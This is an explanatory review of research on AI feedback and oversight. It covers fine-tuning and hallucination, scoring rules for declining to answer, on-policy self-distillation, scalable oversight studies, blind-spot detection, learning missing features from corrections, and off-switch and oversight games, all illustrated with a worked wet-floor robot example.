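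This is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it may seem. These copies answered every question before and after the damage, so the results can't show that they became more willing to guess, and they may have just forgotten facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two other findings that fit the conjecture more closely. When a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. After learning a new fact, it also becomes more likely to produce that fact's answer in unrelated contexts.

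One remedy is to remove facts the model doesn't know from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues found that this prevented most of the damage from long training and barely lowered accuracy when training stopped early. They report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 also matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew. Keeping facts the model only sometimes gets right also helps. Copies trained on such facts reached 43.6 percent accuracy, compared with 40.5 percent for copies trained on facts it always got right.

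### When to decline

Whether a model should guess depends on how the overseer scores mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, answering is worth c − k(1 − c) on average. This is above zero when

c > k/(1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50 percent sure. With k = 3 the threshold is 75 percent, and with k = 9 it is 90 percent.

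The robot's choice of speed follows the same rule, where going slowly takes the place of declining. Going fast risks losing 36 points to gain 4, so k is 9, and the robot should go fast only if it is more than 90 percent sure the floor is dry.

If wrong answers carry no penalty (k = 0), guessing always scores at least as well as declining. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that models keep inventing facts partly because developers optimise them for such tests. They propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before answering.

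Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct birthday, 0 for declining to answer, and −1 for a wrong birthday. A model that has the date scores 1, while one that guesses at random averages −0.99. The guesser's regret is therefore 1.99, of which 1 is the information gap and 0.99 is decision error. Feedback can remove the decision error by training the model to decline, but the information gap remains because the model still doesn't have the date.

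A model has to learn to decline because pretraining leads it to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably haven't appeared at all. The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true, as they tend to after pretraining. A model that answered a fixed list of questions correctly and declined all others would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated in this sense.

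### Learning facts and learning to decline

Gekhman and colleagues also tried teaching the model to decline. In a training set where the model did not know half the facts, they replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7 percent of new questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. A model trained on the original answers responded to every question and got 43.0 percent right. The table converts these results into average scores for three penalties.

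| Penalty for a wrong answer | Trained on the original answers | Trained to decline | Declines every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | −4.70 | −1.66 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the model that always answers scores higher. The model trained to decline overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 0.2. But with a penalty of 9, even that model answers far too often and would score higher if it declined every question. Training on the labels set its threshold for answering, but the best threshold depends on the penalty.

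Declining carried over to new questions, but the facts did not. This is probably because the model has some evidence of its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is correct. Even when the model lacks the answer to a new question, it can have signs that it doesn't know, and training can teach it to respond to them.

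Gekhman and colleagues had to test what the model knew before they could write the "I don't know" labels. An overseer could skip this test by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for declining. It would need to know only the right answer, and the model would learn from its average reward when to decline. For example, if the penalty is 9, answering questions on which the model is 80 percent sure earns an average of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, so the model would learn to decline them. Kalai and colleagues derive this rule for scoring tests, and they support it with a calculation rather than a training experiment.

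### A teacher that has seen the solution

When the model has all the facts, an overseer may want to help it reason better. The usual reinforcement learning methods reward a whole attempt at a mathematics problem according to whether the final answer is right, so the model gets one number for hundreds or thousands of tokens. On-policy self-distillation, a recent alternative, gives feedback on every token. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the method and describes its steps.

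1. The model reads a problem and writes an attempt. In this role it is called the student.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the problem, a worked solution and the student's attempt. It doesn't write anything. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own, which are based only on the problem and the attempt so far.
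4. Training changes the student to make its probabilities more like the teacher's, and the process repeats with a new problem.

The usual measure of the difference at one position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_v p_T(v) log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. Training lowers the average of D over the attempt by raising the probability of tokens the teacher favours more than the student does, and lowering the others. For example, suppose the student would write "wait" with probability 0.3 at some point, and the teacher, having read the solution, gives it a probability of 0.05. Training then makes the student less likely to write "wait" there.

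The method resembles DAgger, since the teacher labels the student's own behaviour. The teacher is no more capable than the student, but it has privileged information.

Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in 2026 and tested it on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The 1.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 36.7 to 43.9 percent. The student wrote one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Robert and Qader point out that 43.9 was the best score during training and the final score was 41.1.

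Estimates of how much time self-distillation saves compared with GRPO vary. Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which one step of self-distillation took almost twice as long as one step of GRPO. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that 50 steps of self-distillation on the 1.7B model took 0.66 hours of processor time, compared with 114 hours for GRPO. Self-distillation raised accuracy from 34.0 percent to 38.0 percent, and GRPO raised it to 37.1 percent. On the 8B model, neither method improved average accuracy in mathematics.

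### Losing the habit of checking

A teacher model that is given the solution has little need to check its work or try another approach, just as an overseer who can see the water has no need to test the floor. The student model may need to do both because it doesn't have the solution.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this does harm. Thinking models write long reasoning before they answer, often stopping to check or change direction. Kaur and colleagues trained five of them on their own attempts, with a teacher that saw the full solution. They tested the trained models on 90 competition problems, allowing almost 39,000 tokens for each attempt.

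| Thinking model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The loss appeared mainly when the models could reason at length. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. When asked to solve the problems, the teacher wrote much shorter solutions and remained accurate because it could read the answer. The students learned to write short solutions without being able to read the answer.

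Training had limited attempts to 4,096 tokens, and that limit alone might have taught the models to stop early. Kaur and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and the larger Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The student's accuracy rose from 37.2 to 39.2 percent when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell from 37.2 to 35.0 percent when the teacher also saw the solution. The length limit was the same in both cases, so the solution caused at least part of the harm.

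Kaur and colleagues then looked at individual words. The original student wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate hardly changed after training with the teacher given only the problem, but fell to 2.54 with the teacher given the solution. In one attempt that ended with the right answer, the teacher given the solution assigned the student's "but" a probability hundreds of thousands of times lower than the student did. All five models in the main experiment also checked, backtracked and hedged less often per 1,000 tokens, though these changes were small. They don't claim that the missing words caused the lower scores.

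Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found reasons to doubt that students get worse because teachers discourage words such as "wait". Their students also got worse when trained on long reasoning, but the same teachers improved students trained on short, direct answers. The teachers discouraged those words in both cases, so this alone can't explain why one group improved and the other got worse. Reducing the training pressure on those words also barely changed how often the students used them.

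What the teacher reads affects how much the student reasons. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) compared teachers that could see the student's earlier reasoning with teachers that could not. The student's reasoning grew longer and accuracy was highest when the teacher could see that reasoning, but the reasoning shrank almost to nothing when the teacher could not.

Rewards for final answers don't have this bias. If checking an intermediate step makes a correct answer more likely, attempts that include the check get higher rewards on average, just as the robot gets credit for testing the floor when whole crossings are scored.

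### Whether the solution matters

A teacher with the solution can use it. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) selected problems that Qwen3 models had failed in 12 attempts. On new attempts, the teacher solved between 0 and 3 percent of them with only the problem, and between 41 and 64 percent with the solution. With the solution, it was also better at continuing from a student's mistake to a correct answer.

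However, the teacher was poor at recognising the student's mistakes, even when it had the solution. Qiu and Agarwal showed it unfinished attempts, some correct so far and some containing an error, and it identified only 13 to 26 percent of the errors. It could apparently reach the right answer by following the solution, without noticing where the student had gone wrong. That limits how useful its token-by-token feedback can be.

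Several groups have tested what the solution adds by giving the teacher something else instead. The table shows how many percentage points the student's accuracy changed with each replacement, compared with giving the teacher the full solution. Many studies turn Qwen3's thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student.

| Study and model | Thinking mode of teacher and student | Answer only | Another problem's solution | No solution |
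|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, five models, short attempts | Same | −4.6 | −1.6 | |
| Li and colleagues, five models, longer attempts | Same | −4.0 | −0.1 | |
| Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 4B | Same | −7.8 | +3.0 | −22.3 |
| Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 8B | Same | | +10.3 | |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B | Same | | +8.1 | |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B | Different | | | +0.9 |
| Tian, Liu and colleagues, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Different | −1.8, +0.2, +0.1 | | |
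| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B | Different | −0.7 | | −1.3 |
| Qiu and Agarwal, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Different | | | +1.4, +15.2, +8.6 |

The most surprising results come from giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) did this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, and told the teacher not to treat the solution as a hint. Students still improved, and the 8B student improved more than it did with the right solution. Shrestha and Tessier (2026) report a similar result in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, where an 8B model's average on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6 to 59.5 percent with the right solution and to 67.6 percent with another problem's. A worked example may change how the teacher approaches a problem, even if it contains nothing about that problem. But when Ichihara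 and colleagues used physics problems instead, accuracy fell and many students repeated themselves without finishing.

The results for teachers with no solution depend heavily on whether the teacher and student use the same thinking mode. A teacher with thinking on has an advantage over a student with thinking off, even without a solution. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiment, students of such teachers outperformed students whose teachers also had the solution, although the 1.4-point difference for the smallest model could be due to chance. If the modes are the same, a teacher without a solution is a copy of the original student and should have nothing to teach. Ichihara and colleagues found that the 4B student's score in this setup fell from 23.2 to 1.2 percent on one competition. Since identical copies would agree on every token at first, the drop may come from a difference in prompts or settings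 rather than from the missing solution.

The solution does sometimes help. Shrestha and Tessier found that it improved the mathematics scores of their two smaller models when the teacher's thinking mode was on. Zhang and colleagues found that a polished solution added 1.3 points for one small model, though the gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In another small model, a full record of the reasoning had added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the original.

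The studies disagree most about giving the teacher only the final answer. Li and colleagues found this much worse than giving it the full solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference for the two larger models, and scores up to 1.6 points higher with short descriptions of the method or the type of problem. Kaur and colleagues found that the answer alone did less harm to thinking models than the full solution. Differences in thinking mode may explain why Tian's results differ from Li's, but in Kaur's study, as in Li's, the teacher and student used the same mode. The answer's content may not matter much, since Li's students did about as well when the teacher was given wrong answers as when it was given right ones.

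Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Robert and Qader note that an AIME competition has only 30 questions, so one question changes a score by more than 3 points. They also cite evidence that even random training signals can improve Qwen models, which most of these studies used. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once, and Tian and colleagues used the best score from each run.

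Still, the larger effects suggest that much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, students gained most on problems that the original model never solved in four direct attempts. The same model solved 62 percent of these problems with its thinking mode on. Self-distillation could improve its performance on them without giving it new information, because it had lacked computation.

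### Overseers who know less than the model

So far the overseer has had the right answer, but people who evaluate language models often don't. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people to reliably judge systems that know more than they do. In an early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question a language model before answering difficult multiple-choice questions. The people and the model together did better than either alone, which suggested that people could make good use of a model they couldn't fully trust.

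*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to correct answers and 5.6 in those that led to incorrect ones. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all. This pattern doesn't prove that people used the strategy, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern was absent on a second test, about long stories that people had no time to read, where their own knowledge would not have helped.

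Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of four-choice questions and a model gets 70 percent right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person guessed on the rest, they would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55 percent. If they used the model's answers instead of guessing, they would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82 percent, without ever judging whether any of the model's answers were right.

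The improvement over the model alone is 12 points, which is the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate on those questions. It shrinks as the model gets better at them. If the model learns everything the person knows, the overseer has no hidden feature left to contribute and the improvement is zero, even if the model still makes many mistakes on other questions.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether people could do better than this with help. They asked 106 freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model that was right on 75 percent of these questions, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Participants were 73 percent accurate with the suggestions and 74 percent without, so neither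 group did better than it would have by accepting every answer.

Research also raised participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less than in its right ones. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Experts judged that only 39 percent of the suggestions for the wrong answers would lead a non-expert in the right direction. The experiment tested simple methods on an older model, and Recchia and colleagues caution that it offers little evidence about more elaborate methods such as debates between models.

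They recommend comparing any oversight method with people who simply see the model's answer, and knew of no published test in which human judges of a leading model had beaten that baseline. The comparison also matters for training. If a model is right 95 percent of the time and its evaluators accept whatever they can't check, they will reward most of its errors as correct answers. More ratings from them would not help, because the evaluators' mistakes all favour the model's existing answers.

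## Detecting a missing feature and supplying it

Once a robot goes slowly on every floor, more feedback can't improve its policy, but it can still reveal what the robot is missing. If the overseer approves of some slow crossings and objects to others when the camera images are identical, either the overseer is inconsistent or the camera isn't recording something. Training averages these conflicting labels, but someone who keeps them separate can locate the problem, then add a sensor or have the robot ask for help.

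### Blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that train in a simulator and then act in a world with features the simulator lacked. In its example, a self-driving car trains in a simulator without ambulances. A road with an ambulance looks the same to the car as a road without one, so it drives on when it should pull over.

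They call an observation a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the situations that produce it. In symbols, observation o is a blind spot for policy π if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for some situation s that the agent observes as o

where A(s, a) is 1 if the overseer finds action a unacceptable in situation s, and 0 otherwise.

Whether grey floor is a blind spot therefore depends on the robot's policy and the overseer's standards. It is a blind spot for a robot that goes fast, because that robot loses 36 points on every wet floor. A robot that goes slowly loses 4 points on a dry floor, so grey floor is a blind spot for it only if the overseer objects to that loss. The information gap is 3.2 in both cases.

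The overseer's labels are noisy in two ways. The first, state representation noise, arises because the agent cannot tell apart situations that the overseer labels separately. For example, a fast robot gets "acceptable" on dry floors and "unacceptable" on wet ones, but records both labels for the same grey image. One correct "unacceptable" label proves that the image is a blind spot, because the definition requires only one bad situation. The image could still be a blind spot after any number of "acceptable" labels, because the bad situation may not have come up yet. If one floor in a hundred is wet, a fast robot has a 37 percent chance of getting 100 "acceptable" labels in a row. Someone who initially considered it equally likely that no floors are wet or that 1 percent are should still think there is a 27 percent chance that 1 percent are wet after those 100 labels.

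Action mismatch noise arises when the overseer demonstrates the task instead of judging what the agent does. The agent then treats any difference between its own action and the overseer's as a sign of a blind spot. But the difference may be harmless, as when the overseer steers left around a pillar, the robot would have gone right, and both sides are dry. This noise gives safe observations bad labels, so it can make the agent too cautious.

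### Learning when to ask

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used such labels to teach an agent when to ask for help.

1. The overseer demonstrates the task, or watches the agent and corrects it when it does something unacceptable. After a demonstration, the overseer can also review the differences and say which of the agent's actions would have been acceptable.
2. An algorithm estimates which observations are blind spots. It starts from the average label for each observation, estimates how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label, and uses these rates to revise its guesses until they settle. If the overseer has judged the agent's own actions, the algorithm assumes that safe observations never receive a bad label.
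3. A classifier learns to predict blind spots at observations the agent hasn't met. Blind spots are rare, so the training data repeat them until they are as common as safe observations.
4. This repetition makes the classifier overestimate how common blind spots are. To correct for this, the method chooses a probability threshold that makes the predicted share of blind spots in held-out data match their share in the training data.
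5. When the predicted probability is above the threshold, the agent asks the overseer what to do and follows the answer. Otherwise it keeps to its original policy.

The classifier can help only if blind spots tend to occur alongside something the agent can observe. An agent that doesn't recognise ambulances may still detect that a vehicle is unusually large. In the wet-floor example every image is the same, so a robot using the classifier could only ask every time or never.

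The 2018 experiments used two simple games. In Catcher, the agent had learned to move a paddle under falling fruit, but the new version included bad fruit that it had to avoid. In FlappyBird, it had learned to fly a bird high and then swoop through gaps between pipes, but in the new version flying high near copper pipes was dangerous. The agent couldn't see the type of fruit or the material of the pipes.

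The table shows the results for FlappyBird. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to the more serious mistakes.

| When the agent asked | Score, strict overseer | Requests | Score, lenient overseer | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Model learned from corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Model learned from unreviewed demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
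| Model learned from reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |

With a lenient overseer, the model trained on corrections closed 58 percent of the performance gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14 percent of the time. The model trained on reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking, even though its labels were more accurate than those from unreviewed demonstrations.

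An overseer demonstrating a copper pipe flies low from the start, where the agent would have flown up. A lenient overseer accepts this difference when reviewing it, because flying up isn't dangerous yet. The model therefore learns that the start is safe, and the agent doesn't ask there. The agent then flies high into a region that the demonstrations never entered, so the model has no labels for the danger there. This explains why the reviewed demonstrations didn't help, but not why the agent scored 57 points less than one that never asked. That gap may be partly chance.

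Without the review, the early difference counts as a blind spot. That label is wrong by the overseer's own standard, but it makes the agent ask in time. Corrections avoid the problem because the agent itself flies toward the danger until the overseer steps in, so the labels cover the places the agent is likely to visit.

In Catcher, too, unreviewed demonstrations from a lenient overseer produced a poor classifier, but the agent's requests for help were useful. The classifier's F1 score on new observations was 0.27, compared with 0.52 for one trained on corrections. An F1 score of 1 means that the classifier finds every blind spot and raises no false alarms. The agent still earned more than one that never asked for help, because it asked while it was far from the bad fruit.

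*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a later journal article by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, reports that the models did better when the overseer and the agent's original policy were not assumed to be optimal.

### Telling a missing feature from carelessness

A robot that speeds across water may be unable to see the water, or it may have seen it and made a mistake. A new sensor would help only in the first case. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart, called the Generative Error Model. An observer who knows the complete situation and the best policy watches an actor, which may be a person or a machine. The model assumes that each of the actor's choices arises as follows:

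- The actor sees the situation without certain features, which are the same every time.
- It fills in the missing features with some assumption, such as that the floor is dry.
- It takes the best action for the situation it has assumed, except that with probability η it acts at random.

The observer then uses Bayes' rule to work out which missing features and which value of η best explain the actor's behaviour.

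Suppose the robot makes 20 crossings, 4 of them on wet floors, and goes fast every time. If it can't see water, assumes that floors are dry and acts at random 1 percent of the time, the probability of this behaviour is about 0.90. If it can see water, the best explanation is that it acts at random 40 percent of the time, which means it picks the wrong speed on a fifth of its crossings. It would then have to choose wrongly on all 4 wet floors and on none of the 16 dry ones, which has a probability of about 0.000045. The behaviour is therefore about 20,000 times more probable under the first explanation.

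Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the model on a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't tell the colours apart. After 100 observed actions, the model assigned 70 percent probability to the correct answer, that colour was the only missing feature. Its estimate of η, the rate of random actions, was much less accurate, at 40 percent instead of the true 10 percent. Allowing for randomness still mattered, because when the agent acted at random 30 percent of the time and the researchers fixed η at 1 percent, the model wrongly inferred additional blind spots from the random actions.

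They also asked people to memorise three recipes and prepare 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where the salt and sugar looked identical. About 24 percent of the actions were errors, but less than a third of those came from confusing salt and sugar. The model identified exactly these two missing features about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for a random guess.

The model can show that a feature doesn't affect the actor's choices, but not why. A robot whose network doesn't use a visible sheen would produce the same record as one whose camera can't detect it. The model can also misclassify sensible caution. If the robot tested the floor before crossing, the model would treat the test as a random action, because someone who can see the floor never needs to test it.

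### Corrections the robot cannot explain

The agent can also look for missing features itself, by checking whether it can explain the overseer's corrections. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops this method for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The arm has a short list of features a person might care about, such as its distance from the table, and normally takes each push as evidence of how much these features matter. But if the person is trying to keep a coffee cup upright, and the list doesn't include the cup's angle, the arm will draw the wrong conclusion.

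Their method estimates how well the known features explain a push, which they call situational confidence:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight the person places on saving effort. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table will push it straight down, so u is close to u\* and β is high. Someone trying to level the cup may also lower the arm slightly, but with much more effort than lowering it requires, so β is low.

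When β is low, the arm can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the push. In one demonstration, an arm that always trusted its features learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate. The arm that estimated β changed its behaviour much less, but it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

Bobu and colleagues warn that the robot may explain a correction quite well with the wrong feature. For example, if the overseer brakes the robot on a wet floor, a preference for low speeds explains the braking perfectly. The robot would find a problem only after many crossings, when no single speed preference could explain why the overseer brakes on some floors and not others.

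In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) went on to let the robot learn the missing feature. When the robot can't explain a correction, it asks the person for "feature traces". To teach it to keep away from a laptop, for instance, the person moves the arm from above the laptop to a comfortable distance. A neural network then learns a number that falls along every trace, from about the same starting value to about the same lower value in each.

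A few traces provide a lot of data, because each pair of points on a trace is a comparison. Ten traces of 39 points give 7,410 comparisons within traces and another 90 between their starts and ends. The robot adds the new feature to its list and uses it to reinterpret the original correction. In three tasks, the rewards learned this way were closer to the true reward than those a standard method learned from demonstrations. Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught useful features in a simulator. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations, where the person first teaches each feature separately.

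The new feature still has to be a function of what the robot already senses. The arm received the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, so it could calculate the distance to the laptop. Feature traces could teach the warehouse robot to respond to a visible sheen, but not to water its camera can't detect.

A successor from October 2026, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato), lets the person move the objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. If a cup stands beside the laptop, pulling the arm away from one also pulls it away from the other, and none of the tested models could learn from such traces that only the laptop mattered. When the person moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned a feature close to the correct one.

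The researchers also tried to teach a robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The 2020 method learned the same feature for open and closed cups, because its input didn't include whether the cup was open. Two models that received this information made almost no error with the closed cup. The researchers provided all the traces themselves and entered by hand whether the cup was open, so a robot in use would still need a way to sense this.

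### How much a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a limit on the harm that missing features can do to a learner that copies a teacher. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with the list of weights w scaled to have length 1. A matrix A converts the full list of features into what the learner sees. The teaching risk is

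ρ = max w · v, over all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

Each v is a change in the features that the learner can't see, so ρ measures how much such a change can affect the reward. It is 0 if nothing relevant is hidden and 1 if everything relevant is. If the learner matches the teacher on every feature it can see, the difference in reward between them is at most

ρ × |μ_T − μ_L|

where μ_T and μ_L list the average amount of each feature under the teacher's policy and the learner's.

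In the wet-floor example, we can take the features to be a slow crossing, a fast dry crossing and a fast wet crossing, with weights of 6, 10 and −30. Dividing the weights by 32.2 scales them to length 1. The robot can't tell a fast dry crossing from a fast wet one, and ρ is 0.88. If it goes fast 80 percent of the time, as the overseer does, then 16 percent of its crossings are fast and wet where the overseer's would have been fast and dry. The distance between their two lists of feature frequencies is 0.226, so the limit is 0.88 × 0.226 × 32.2 = 6.4 points, which is exactly what the robot loses by copying the overseer.

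Usually nobody knows the learner's policy in advance, so the general version of the limit uses the largest distance between any two policies. For the wet floor, this gives a limit of 37 points, which isn't much help. Haug and colleagues also found the general limit too pessimistic in their experiments, where learners often did well despite a fairly high teaching risk.

They show that a teacher may do better by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. Suppose five cells in a row have rewards rising from left to right, from −1 to 1, and the learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and stay near it. But a learner that copies how often this teacher visits the middle cell can match it equally well by going to the left-hand end. If the teacher instead moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst the learner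 can do is move between the middle cell and the one to its left, which loses much less reward.

The other option is to give the learner more features, which for a robot may mean installing a sensor. Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. In simulated grids, it did much better than adding features at random. It did nearly as well as choosing features by simulating the learner's performance with each one, and was far quicker.

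However, teaching risk does not depend on whether the learner's actions can influence a feature. If the score also includes the hidden parcel's value of 0 or 40, the teaching risk is 0.95. A parcel sensor would reduce it to 0.55, and a water sensor only to 0.78, so the algorithm would install the parcel sensor first. The robot would learn what it was carrying but still cross every floor at the same speed as before. Simulating the robot's performance would avoid this mistake.

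### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on where the information is.

| Remedy | When it works | Average on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a new feature | The observations contain the evidence, but the agent ignores it | 9.2 if the camera records a sheen, otherwise 6 |
| Memory | The agent observed the evidence earlier | 9.2 if there was a sign at the door, otherwise 6 |
| New sensor | The observations don't contain the evidence | 9.2, minus the cost of the sensor |
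| Request for help | The overseer can see the feature and answer in time | 9.2, minus the cost of asking |
| Handing over the decision | The overseer also knows whatever relevant facts the agent knows | 9.2, minus the cost of the overseer's time |

Asking before every crossing, like testing the floor, is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 3.2 points each time. If each request carries a penalty of 1 point, a perfect sensor with a one-time penalty of 500 points would break even after 500 crossings. If no overseer were available to ask, it would break even after 157.

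If the robot can see something that makes water more or less likely, it can ask less often. If each request carries a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile only when the probability of a wet floor is between about 3 and 75 percent. Below that range, the robot should go fast without asking. Above it, the robot should go slowly without asking, because the answer would rarely change its decision. The agent in the 2018 method for blind spots keeps its original policy whenever it doesn't ask, so it has to ask even when danger is almost certain.

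An agent can ask for help only if it recognises that it needs it, while an overseer with control can act without being asked. But the overseer may overlook things too. Ramakrishnan's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, considers an agent and a person who each attend to only some of the relevant features, and describes a method for identifying when the agent should hand control to the person.

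### Deferring when each side knows something

On the wet floor, the overseer knows everything the robot knows and more. If we ignore the demand on the overseer's time, the robot loses nothing by always waiting for approval before it goes fast. Garber and colleagues prove this for their off-switch game, in which an agent and a human want the same outcome, and the agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow or stop the action. If the human observes everything relevant that the agent observes, there is a best pair of policies in which the agent always waits. If the reverse is true, there is a best pair in which it never waits.

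The answer changes when the human and the assistant each have information the other lacks. In the paper's example, the assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
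|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which averages 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code at worst fails harmlessly and the human can still stop new code from crashing an old system. If the human and the assistant could tell each other what they knew, they would average 2.

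Garber and colleagues show that an agent can defer less when the human knows more. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant should always wait if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The human can then infer from the assistant's waiting which type of code it has, and a better-informed human can make more use of this. Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less. In these examples, deferring less earns a higher payoff, so how often an agent defers is a poor measure of how well it cooperates. The results assume that the human is rational, that asking doesn't reduce the payoff and that the game lasts one round.

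*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds penalties and repeated decisions. At each step, an agent either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or is ready to step in. In a simulated grid, the agent's original policy went through lava. The human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one and didn't know where the goal was. Still, the agent learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to step in there, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the agent and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the pair committed fewer safety violations.

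Asking may fail if the human doesn't understand what a request means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but its operator can't see this. Taking the item is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a bad bracket, so going ahead seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average. An operator who goes by this estimate will approve the action even if the robot asks. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot takes the item without asking, and the shelf collapses.

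If the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad, the operator will stop it, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. Even without this understanding, the operator would step in if the estimated chance of a bad bracket rose from 30 percent to just above 34 percent. Over repeated rounds, accidents could raise the estimate that far. The robot's requests could too, if the operator learns to treat them as warnings, but in Tong's model a request can change the operator's readiness to step in only from the next round.
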